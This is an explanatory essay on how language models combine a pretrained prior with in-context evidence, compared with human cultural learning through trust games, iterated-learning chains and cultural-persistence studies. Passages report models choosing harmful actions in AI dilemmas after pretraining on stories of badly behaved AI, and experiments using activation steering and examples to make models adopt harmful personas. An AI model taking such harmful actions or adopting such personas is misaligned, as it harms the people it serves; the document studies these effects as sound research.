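# Pretraining as a slow prior and context as fast learning in language-model agents, compared with human cultural learning

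## What are the slow prior and the fast learner?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and it learns at two speeds. The slow learning is pretraining, the long first stage in which a training procedure uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. The fast learning happens when the model is in use. Its behaviour changes as soon as it reads something new in its context, the text it can read while producing an answer, but its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Some compare pretraining to the culture a person inherits, and in-context learning to what the person then picks up from experience. The comparison is most relevant to agents, models that act over many steps and keep records of what happened, because they use both kinds of learning in every decision.

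### One agent in a trust game

The trust game is economists' standard test of whether an agent will trust a partner with money. A sender starts with a sum, say $10, and chooses how much of it to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns as much or as little as he likes. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who expects such a receiver sends nothing. People rarely play that way. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that people usually send about half the sum.

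In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play a version of this game for up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves, and varied how many past rounds each copy could see. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 0.2% of the time when it could see no past rounds and 45.7% when it could see the last twenty. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from 5.3% to 99.2%. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 3.4% of the time with no past rounds visible, 99.3% with three, and 14.8% with twenty. The content of the record seems to explain much of the effect. In a further test with 80 visible rounds, the researchers replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, even though the record was as long as before.

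These partners met repeatedly, so they were not really strangers. The near-zero starting figures also don't measure distrust well, because an agent that cannot see the last round cannot reward or punish anyone for it. Such an agent has little reason to cooperate, even with a decent partner.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) come closer to the question about strangers in *Social Priors*. They further trained copies of one finished model on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads. One set of documents described people who use AI assistants mainly to help others, and another described people who use them mainly to exploit others. The copies then played the sender. With no record of the partner, the copy trained on documents about helpful people sent more. In the version of the experiment that used OLMo-3.1-32B, it sent an unfamiliar person $3.4, while the other copy sent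 $1.1. In the main version, which used Qwen3-32B, the two copies sent roughly $8.6 and $7.3 after seeing ten records of generous returns. After ten records of a partner who kept nearly everything, they sent $4.3 and $0.08. The earlier training shifted how much the copies sent at the start, and the records then changed both amounts substantially but left some difference between them.

### What survives a cleared memory

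The weights stayed fixed while these games ran, so whatever the agents learned from the records was in the context. Agent memory means notes or records that are stored outside the weights and put back into the context when the agent needs them. It can be a plain transcript of recent rounds, or it can include lessons and worked procedures from past attempts. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the context. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour by changing c or by changing θ, and changing θ is called in-weights learning.

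Clearing the memory empties c and returns the Llama agent to 0.2%, but everything in θ remains. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, a simulated person who runs on a language model. Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. If her memory holds a note that her friend Bob wants the apple, she will probably take the banana. If the banana is replaced with a plate, she needs no note to tell her that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in the weights. Erasing her memory removes the note about Bob but leaves her knowledge about plates.

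Pretraining produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual order. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to recognise and answer instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback follows: people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Like pretraining, both steps change the weights, so their effects remain after the agent's memory is cleared.

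### Prior, evidence and posterior

A prior is the probability an agent gives to a claim before it sees new evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. In this comparison, the model's weights supply the prior and the context supplies the evidence.

A prior is easiest to combine with evidence in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false, because the prior and independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. Suppose an agent gives a new partner a 20% chance of being reliable. The odds are 1 to 4, or −1.39 in natural log odds. The partner then returns money twice. If a reliable partner is three times as likely to do so each time as an unreliable one, each return adds 1.10. The total is 0.81, which is odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A more trusting agent that began at 80% would finish at 97%. The gap between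 the two agents shrinks from 60 percentage points to 28 but stays at 2.77 in log odds.

Kumar and colleagues also gave their models requests that could serve good or bad ends, each preceded by five earlier requests from the same fictional user. In most copies, an exploitative history raised the probability that the model inferred bad intent by 0.26 to 0.29 compared with a prosocial one. The difference was 0.00 in the copy with the antisocial reading, but that copy already inferred bad intent in 99% of such requests with no history at all. Evidence strong enough to raise the probability from 15% to 43% would raise it from 98% to only 99.5%, so the result can't show whether the copy doesn't respond to evidence or was already too close to 100% for a response to be visible.

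Priors are hard to observe directly because every prompt gives the model a little evidence. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates them through iterated learning, a chain in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. A model sees five past exchanges from a trust game and predicts what share of the money the next receiver will return. A simulation produces five new exchanges at that share, and the model sees only those when it predicts again. The chain runs for 30 steps. Each step passes on so little evidence that the influence of the initial data fades, and the predictions of a learner that updates by the rules of probability come to reflect its own prior expectation.

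Expectations varied considerably across 20 models. Human receivers return about 37% of what they get. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human distribution, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower. At least for GPT-4.1, the chain's prior seems to reflect something real about the model, since it predicted the model's own choices as a receiver with an error of 0.119, compared with 0.161 for a flat prior. A prior from human data did nearly as well, with an error of 0.127.

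### The comparison with culture

Cultural learning means acquiring beliefs and skills from other people, by imitation, teaching or language. Culture is cumulative when improvements build up across generations beyond what one person could work out alone. A person therefore meets their first stranger with expectations that come partly from other people's dealings with strangers. On this view, a pretrained model does something similar. Leibo and colleagues take the comparison furthest, likening pretraining to slow learning in the brain's cortex and in-context learning to the quick recording of episodes in the hippocampus. In their account, consolidation connects the two by moving what a system learned in context or memory into its weights, and the replay of memories in sleep may do the same for people. But this comparison is a premise of their theory of human behaviour, which treats people as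 if they ran on language models, and it still needs independent evidence.

### Four claims

The idea of a slow prior and a fast learner bundles several claims together, and each of them could be false.

1. Pretraining sets an agent's starting beliefs. If so, a change in the pretraining text should change what the agent does with an empty memory.
2. Context changes those beliefs quickly. A handful of records should move the agent's answer while the weights stay fixed.
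3. The two effects are separate. A researcher should be able to change the starting belief without changing how far a given record moves it, and the reverse.
4. The arrangement resembles human culture and individual experience closely enough for knowledge of one to help predict the other.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on starting beliefs. It compared models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the text about AI systems they were pretrained on. Each model faced dilemmas in which an AI assistant could take a well-behaved or a harmful action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most talk of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding stories of well-behaved AI, about 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%, while adding stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. On dilemmas that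 the added stories did not cover, the stories of well-behaved AI still reduced harmful choices, from 40% to 6%, but the stories of badly behaved AI did not increase them. The experiment concerns how AI behaves rather than whether strangers keep their word, but it has the design needed to test the claim about starting beliefs. Kumar and colleagues trained models that had already been through both stages, so their trust results are about reading in general more than about pretraining.

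The trust games support the claim about speed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) points out that agents with persistent memory can develop beliefs beyond those they started with. Fast changes are not always improvements, as GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 99.3% to 14.8% shows.

The claim of separation is more doubtful, and it can be false even if the claims about starting beliefs and speed are both true. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at successive stages of training, in six games where players choose whether to cooperate. When the visible history was lengthened from two rounds to forty, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning, and 11 points after later training on preferences or rewards. Further training thus changed how the models responded to a longer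 record, as well as how much they cooperated. Some of this may come from the records themselves, because each model played against copies of itself and so generated its own history. The result also concerns post-training, and pretraining could have a different effect.

The trust results of Kumar and colleagues also include a pattern that fixed starting points and steadily accumulating evidence would not produce. After three records of exploitation, both copies of Qwen sent nothing, but after ten, the amounts they sent differed again.

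### Breadth, amount, content and ability

"More pretraining" can mean several things. The breadth of pretraining is how many different tasks, topics, periods and communities the text covers. Its amount is how much text there is. A trillion words of recent English news is a larger but much narrower corpus than a hundred billion words of court records, letters, repair manuals and sermons in forty languages. Content is the claims in the text, for example that strangers usually repay a loan. Ability is how well the finished model performs on tests of skill and knowledge. Ability tends to rise with the amount of text and may rise with breadth too, so it is easy to mistake an effect of ability for an effect of breadth.

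Controlled studies so far have mostly tested content. Kumar and colleagues built each set of documents from the same 1,625 scenarios and kept tasks, settings and genres fixed, varying only the motives of the people in them. This held breadth constant, and scores on standard benchmarks stayed broadly similar. Tice and colleagues kept the amount of text nearly equal, and average ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Their filter comes closest to testing breadth, because it removed most of the documents on one topic and replaced them with repeats of other documents. But the removed documents also contained claims about how AI behaves, so topic and content changed together. Any experiment on breadth will face this problem, because adding a community's writing to a corpus also adds that community's beliefs.

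A model's ability seems separate from its prior. Yan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how human-like a model's expectations were and its score on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, or on a test of instruction-following. A highly capable model can start out either more or less suspicious than people are.

### What post-training adds to the prior

Post-training also changes a model's starting beliefs, and most people only use models that have been through it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on different sets of conversations and tracked their stance on contested questions. A small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became much more neutral on immigration. Its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When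 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the same model barely moved towards neutrality (0.01) and instead became more supportive of immigration. Later training on preferences usually changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data sets tend to express similar values.

The starting belief does not always match the data, either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained base models on survey answers and varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority opinion from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training covered, the models leaned further towards the dominant group than the data did. Developers' tuning choices also shift models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that tuning made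 Llama more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norms.

Pretraining can still affect a model's behavior after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on extra stories of well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI had been the worst of the four before post-training, but it now did better than the ordinary one. Because the models' ranking changed, a finished assistant's starting beliefs are weak evidence of what pretraining alone contributed. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing twin models, which share an architecture and a training budget and differ only in their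 pretraining text, either before post-training or after giving them all the same post-training, as Tice and colleagues did.

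## In what sense does culture give people a prior?

People inherit a prior from parents, neighbours and teachers. How good it is depends on how earlier generations formed their beliefs and how much the world has changed since.

### When copying beats trial and error

Learning alone takes time and risks mistakes, but it gives current information. Copying is quicker and less risky, but the information may be out of date. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have modelled this trade-off in many forms. Their 1996 paper *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* looks back over those models and concludes that natural selection favours people who keep the behaviour they have copied when individual learning is difficult or unreliable and the environment varies, but not too much. Genes could fix the right behaviour if the environment hardly ever changed, and parents' advice would be worthless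 if it changed completely every generation.

Copying also requires someone who has the skill. In one of the 1996 models, a learner observes several people from the previous generation and picks up a skill if any of them has it. Copying saves more effort when a skill is hard to discover, but such skills are also rarer among people who learn alone. If each person has a 5% chance of discovering a skill, there is only a 40% chance that a group of ten includes someone who has it.

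In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition to show how much people depend on inherited knowledge. Ice trapped his two ships at King William Island in 1846. The crew had a three-year supply of food and about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen had far fewer men to feed, but it suggests that intelligence and motivation could not replace local knowledge.

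### Rogers's limit on copying

It is tempting to conclude that copying makes a population better off because it spreads the cost of each discovery over many people. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that this does not follow. He imagined a species whose environment has two possible states, each with its own best behaviour. The right behaviour adds b to an animal's baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but pay a share c of the benefit to do so. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a probability u that chance picks the state of the environment afresh. If p is the share of copiers, the two fitnesses are:

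- individual learner: w + b(1 − c)
- copier: w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Rogers illustrated this with w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. An individual learner then has a fitness of 1.1. The first copier has a fitness of 1.2, because nearly everyone she might imitate has checked the environment recently, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers more often imitate other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when copiers make up 56% of the population, because their fitness has then fallen to 1.1 as well. The population is then exactly as fit as it was before anyone copied. Copiers now choose correctly only 55% of the time, and they match individual learners' fitness only because they don't lose fitness by learning for themselves.

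Boyd and colleagues report that the basic result also holds in more realistic models. An inherited belief can therefore benefit the individual who holds it without benefiting the group. Rogers still thought human culture was probably adaptive, and he listed what his model left out. His copiers do not prefer successful people or useful behaviours, they never improve what they copy, and they copy regardless of how good their own information is.

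In some later models, learners gain by using inherited beliefs together with evidence. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed learners who copy first and try for themselves if the copied behaviour fails. According to the tutorial *Model 19*, these learners outcompete both pure copiers and pure individual learners. Boyd and colleagues describe a similar benefit when people learn for themselves only if the evidence is clear and easy to get, and copy otherwise.

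### How much weight tradition deserves

The animals in Rogers's model either copy others or learn for themselves, but a person can do both. Perreault, Moya and Boyd (2012), in *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning*, modelled copying and individual learning as a single inference. Each individual observes what some members of the previous generation do, gets a private cue about the current environment, and combines the two using the rules of probability. They found that selection favours heavy reliance on other people when the environment changes slowly or when private cues are poor.

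*Evolution of Social Learning with Payoff and Content Bias* (2022) restates the model's decision rule, which becomes a sum when written in log odds. Suppose a fraction p of the previous generation has the behaviour that suits today's environment. Each person seen doing A adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds that A is right, each person seen doing B subtracts the same amount, and the private cue adds its own term.

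Suppose a learner sees four people doing A and one doing B. If the environment is fairly stable and p is 0.7, A's lead of three people adds 2.54 to the log odds, which makes A 93% likely to be right. Some private cues in the 2022 simulations were so weak that someone acting on the cue alone would choose correctly 54% of the time. A cue that weak typically moves the log odds by about 0.2, so even if it favours B, the learner should still be 91% confident in A. If the environment changes so often that p is only 0.55, seeing the same five people makes A 65% likely to be right.

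The example also shows why Perreault and colleagues expect people to be conformist. The majority is four out of five, or 80%, but in the stable environment the learner should be more than 80% confident in its choice. The 2022 follow-up added information about how well other people were doing. This information helped most when private cues were poor and the environment changed quickly, the same conditions in which plain copying tends to mislead.

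### Slow learning: beliefs that last for centuries

If these models are roughly right, people whose ancestors lived in stable conditions should give tradition more weight. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested this with climate records. They divided the years 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations, measured how much average temperature varied between generations in each place, and matched those places to the ancestors of people alive today. Across 74 countries, one standard deviation more instability was associated with people valuing tradition 0.20 points less on a six-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. Among ethnic groups within the same country, the effect was only about 0.05 standard deviations.

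They also looked at whether old habits survived. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, each extra percentage point of women in the workforce in 1970 was associated with an extra 0.66 of a point in 2012. In the least stable country, the relationship was about zero. They then studied the American-born daughters of immigrant mothers, comparing women in the same metropolitan area. Of these women, 32% had married someone with roots in their mother's country, and one standard deviation more ancestral climate instability lowered this share by 4.4 percentage points. Because the women being compared lived in the same area, the local climate can't explain the difference.

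The evidence from individuals is now in some doubt. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, a replication by Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), found that parts of the computer code did not match the methods described in Giuliano and Nunn's article. After Bertoli and colleagues corrected most of the mismatches, the effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn published a reply and a correction, but the 2026 version of the replication still found several inconsistencies affecting a substantial portion of the observations. This criticism does not affect the comparisons between countries, but those are the weakest part of the design because countries differ in so many other ways. *Persistence* (2023), which re-analysed seven papers on how ancestors' values and experiences affect their descendants, found "moderate evidence"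 of long-term effects that pass through parents.

Giuliano and Nunn mainly measure how strongly people hold to inherited beliefs. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales focus more on which beliefs people inherit. In *Social Capital as Good Culture* (2008), they explicitly treat trust as a prior. In their model, parents pass on a belief about how trustworthy other people are, which tends to be too cautious. A child who starts out distrustful has few dealings with strangers and so gathers little evidence that could correct her. Distrust can therefore persist after its causes are gone, and a temporary period when trusting others brings large benefits can raise trust permanently. In *Long-Term Persistence* (2016), they found that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages have more civic capital today than similar nearby cities that did not. The 2008 model also complicates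 the claim that prior and evidence have separate effects, because in it the prior determines how much evidence a person sees.

Culture can change quickly. Giuliano and Nunn point to the village of Peri, on the island of Manus, and to the Polynesian community of Tikopia, both of which gave up traditional practices for European customs within one generation.

### Fast learning: what people live through

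In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used decades of American household surveys to compare people who had lived through different stock returns. Those who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own stocks and more pessimistic about future returns. Recent years counted for more than distant ones, especially among the young. Their 2016 paper, *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, found that people also rely on the inflation they have lived through when they forecast future inflation.

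*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares the inflation forecasts of Americans over 60, who remembered the 1970s, with those of Americans under 40 before, during and after the inflation of 2021. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the official figures, the older group's median forecast for the coming year was 4.0% and the younger group's was 3.0%. The gap had been around half a percentage point before 2020. It peaked at nearly two points in mid-2021 and had essentially vanished by 2024, when the younger group had lived through high inflation too.

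Stevanović takes this as support for Malmendier and Nagel. The closing of the gap does fit their account, but its opening fits less well. People with fewer years of experience should revise their forecasts more in response to each new figure, yet the older group revised faster. Older people may have recognised a situation they had seen before rather than updated a running average. Old and young also buy different things, so they may have faced different price rises.

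These changes took years, so they are fast only compared with beliefs that last for centuries. People's experience of the 1970s was evidence at the time, and by 2021 their memory of it had become part of their prior.

### What a long chain of learners ends up believing

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007), Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed how a belief changes as it passes through many people. Each learner in their chain sees data that the previous learner produced, calculates a posterior, samples a hypothesis from it, and produces data for the next learner. They proved that the probability of a learner picking each hypothesis converges to its probability under the prior that the learners bring to the task. Yan and colleagues' trust-game chains rely on this result.

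The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis h comes from the prior P(h), and she produces data d with probability P(d | h). Averaged over hypotheses, the data then have the probability P(d) that the next learner's own prior implies. He draws a hypothesis h′ from his posterior, so the probability that he ends up with h′ is

Σ<sub>d</sub> P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′).

Once the distribution of hypotheses matches the prior, it therefore stays the same from one learner to the next. If every learner has the same prior and the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, the distribution will approach the prior from any starting point.

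As an example, suppose that each learner estimates how many strangers repay a loan. The learners' prior has a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 2, so it counts for as much as two observations. Each learner sees eight loans, made up by the previous learner to match what she believes, and has a posterior mean of (1 + number repaid) / 10. On average, each generation keeps 8/10 of the previous generation's deviation from 0.5. If the first believes that 90% of strangers repay, the average belief after t generations is

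0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8<sup>t</sup>.

It falls to 0.82, then 0.76, and to about 0.54 after ten generations. Although no learner reasons badly, each adds the same prior again, so a weak assumption gradually outweighs what the founders knew.

The 0.54 is an average over many chains, and beliefs within a single chain would vary widely because eight loans are a noisy sample. If the prior is a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown proportion, then a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 2 make every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A society far down the chain is then as likely to hold a belief near 0.1 as one near 0.9, whatever its founders thought.

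The theorem depends on learners sampling from their posteriors. Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate a weak bias instead. Boyd and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which biases too weak to detect in one person's decisions had strong effects over a chain of several "generations".

People also see the world for themselves. Aaron Beppu and Griffiths added this to the chain in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (2009) and found that the outcome depends on what each generation passes on. In the loan example, suppose 90% of strangers actually repay, and each learner sees eight real loans as well as the eight that the previous learner made up. The average belief now settles at 0.82. A person with no ancestors would reach the same average from eight real loans, so in the long run the inherited examples add nothing. As in Rogers's model, copying has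 become common without leaving anyone better informed.

Now suppose each learner passes on her whole belief, including how much evidence supports it, and the next learner adopts it as his prior. The original assumption then enters the calculation only once. After ten generations, the belief rests on 80 real loans and averages 0.89, and it keeps approaching 0.9.

### Two meanings of "prior"

For an individual, culture is the prior and personal experience is the evidence. Griffiths and Kalish use the terms differently. In their model, what a learner receives from other people is data, and the prior is the bias she had before receiving any. Perreault and colleagues also treat other people's behaviour as evidence, and their learners start from even odds.

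Calling culture a prior or evidence makes no difference to a single decision, because log odds add up to the same total in any order. The distinction matters a great deal over many generations, because a belief that each generation adopts as its prior can last indefinitely, while one passed down as a handful of examples fades towards the learners' own bias. It can therefore be true both that culture is a prior and that chains of learners return to the prior, even if the inherited belief disappears.

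The learners' bias may also come from culture. Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that the beliefs, norms and skills people acquire early filter what they accept later. If so, people from different cultures would bring different priors to the same chain, and those priors could change over time, which the theorem does not allow for. The bias that Yan and colleagues found in language models is there before the chain starts, but much of it presumably came from human writing and so is also cultural.

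### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compare cumulative culture to a ratchet, which can turn forwards but not slip back. Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton define it more exactly in *What Is Cumulative Cultural Evolution?* (2018). Someone changes a behaviour, others learn the new version, it works better, and the cycle repeats so that the improvements build up. This requires retention, so that each generation can start from what the last one achieved, and selection, so that better versions replace worse ones.

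Boyd and colleagues describe an example of both in the kayaks of West Greenland. Hunters there could not aim a gun before the kayak veered off course. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer attached a partly submerged board to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it worked poorly. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the boards happened to keep the kayak steady. Over the next 50 years, hunters made further small improvements that led to the modern keel, which no one had designed from scratch.

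Retention can fail even when a skill is useful. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost kayaks, bows and fishing spears after an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make them. The survivors remembered that such tools existed but could not recreate them, and went without for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, argue that cumulative culture probably depends far more on how reliably people preserve knowledge than on how efficiently they refine it. In the original loan chain, without any real loans, the average belief after ten generations is 0.83 if each learner passes on 98 examples, compared with 0.54 if each passes on eight. The average still falls over the generations, because better retention only slows the loss.

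Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, tested the role of selection with learners that were each a single simulated neuron with two inputs. There were two possible solutions, and about 70% of learners working alone found the easier one. When they copied each other indiscriminately, they all ended up with the easier one. The researchers then made learners respond more strongly to teachers who were closer to the harder solution, which they took to be more useful. When this preference was strong enough, a single learner with the harder solution converted the other 99. The researchers built in which teachers were worth following, whereas people have to work that out from signs such as a hunter's catch or reputation.

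## Does a model treat pretraining as a prior and context as evidence?

An agent is Bayesian if it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, as the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chains do. Developers don't build this into language models, and pretraining only adjusts a model to predict text better. Even so, some researchers think that models come to learn from context in a roughly Bayesian way, with pretraining supplying the prior, while others have tested the idea and think it fails.

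### Working out what kind of text this is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested how predicting text could lead to Bayesian inference. Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, a nationality and then an occupation. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it can tell from the first sentences what kind of document it is, so pretraining favours models that infer a hidden "concept" behind their context.

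The same skill could explain how models learn from examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the model used the two examples to infer which of its existing patterns to apply, and learned nothing new about nationality from them.

Xie and colleagues wrote the model's prediction as an average over concepts, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes it:

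p(output | prompt) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p(output | c, prompt) p(c | prompt).

As examples accumulate, the model should put more of its weight on the right concept. "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves this for an idealised model that has fitted its pretraining text perfectly, where each document comes from a simple random process set by a concept. A list of examples is unlike those documents because it jumps abruptly from one example to the next, whereas a real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof holds if the concept appeared in pretraining and each example gives more information about it than the jumps destroy.

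Small networks trained on synthetic text of this kind learned from examples in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. But larger networks learned better from context even when they predicted the pretraining text no better, which the theory doesn't explain. The order of the examples also affected the answers, and this became the main objection to the Bayesian account of real models.

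### Prior odds plus evidence

Suppose that only a concept c and its opposite c′ matter, and call the context x. Bayes' rule gives p(c | x) = p(c) p(x | c) / p(x), and likewise for c′. Dividing one equation by the other removes p(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, and the second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the context than c′ does. If the items in the context are independent once the concept is known, the log likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per item.

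If each item of evidence adds 0.5 to the log odds, a model with a prior of 1% (log odds of −4.6) reaches even odds after about 9 items, and one with a prior of 10% (−2.2) after about 4. The first item raises a belief of 1% to only 1.6%, but it would raise a belief of 50% to 62%. As evidence builds up at a constant rate, the model's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off near 100%, so behaviour can change suddenly.

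Now suppose that the weight of evidence grows only with the square root of the number of items, so that N items add 0.5√N. The 1% prior then needs about 84 items and the 10% prior about 19. The model with the 1% prior now needs more than four times as many items as the other, up from about twice as many, so a difference in priors lasts much longer when later evidence counts for less.

Pretraining can affect the likelihood in this formula as well as the prior. The context supplies x, but the weights determine p(x | c), the probability the model would give to that context if c were true. A model trained on many stories about swindlers who repay small loans to win people's trust should treat a repaid loan as weaker evidence of honesty than other models do, and it may also give honesty a lower prior probability. A model could therefore fit the formula perfectly without the effects of pretraining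 and context being separate.

### Moving the prior by steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of shifting the prior and giving the model examples add together. Their main experiment used five personas, each with 1,000 statements that a model had to accept or reject as something it would say. Three of the personas had harmful personality traits, and two had bleak views about morality or the meaning of life. Each persona would accept half of its statements, so a model couldn't match it by always agreeing. The researchers put up to 128 statements in the context, each with the persona's answer, and measured the probability that the model would answer the next statement as the persona would.

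They moved the prior with activation steering. Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. The researchers took the average difference between activations for answers that matched the persona and answers that didn't, and added a multiple m of this difference while the model was running. If the model represents its belief in the persona along that direction, steering should shift the log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains. This gives

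log odds = a·m + b + γN<sup>1−α</sup>,

where b is the prior, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the strength of the evidence and N is the number of examples. The value of α determines how quickly additional examples lose force. At α = 0 every example counts equally, and γ = 0.5 with α = 0.5 gives the square-root case above.

Bigelow and colleagues estimated these four numbers from some steering strengths and used them to predict behaviour at the others. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. In all three models, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve as examples were added, and steering towards the persona made it rise after fewer examples. The formula also predicted how many examples Llama-3.1-8B would need before the persona's answer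 became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, but the formula fitted its behaviour equally well.

The pattern extended beyond unpopular personas. In another task, the researchers swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" and had models label sentences from financial news. The models needed many more examples to learn the new meanings, but the correlation was still 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to claim, such as an interest in science.

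This is good evidence that steering and examples add in log odds, at least over the range tested, but not that pretraining and examples do. The researchers left the pretraining unchanged, and they estimated b from the model's answers instead of measuring the prior separately. A model with different pretraining might have a different γ or α as well as a different b. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the pretraining text and the number of examples.

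The fit has other limits. Every example supported the same persona, so the experiment didn't test how models handle conflicting evidence. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Very strong steering pushed the models towards answering at random, and steering had no clear effect on one model, Phi-4-mini. A high correlation can't identify the mechanism, since any two influences that add before passing through an S-shaped curve would produce much the same data. Bayes' rule doesn't require later examples to count for less, but Bigelow and colleagues built this into the formula because earlier studies had observed it.

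### Coins and fading evidence

Researchers can calculate exactly what a model should predict about a coin flip. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first asked models to complete 50 differently worded sentences about a coin flip. Every model favoured heads. They then told the models how biased the coin was, for instance that it landed on heads 20% of the time. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when told that the coin always or never landed on heads.

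Showing the models actual flips had more effect than describing the bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably and more flips improved them further, though Llama-3.1-8B's predictions still didn't fully match the coin's bias after 100. A plain statement of the bias should have helped more than three flips, so the models were not weighting evidence by how informative it was.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin partway through, so that it landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. An ordinary Bayesian learner who assumes a fixed coin starts with counts of heads and tails set by the prior and adds one to the matching count after each flip, so it adapts slowly to the change. The models' predictions were closer to those of a learner that multiplies both counts by a factor d below 1 before adding each new flip, so that older flips gradually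 lose influence.

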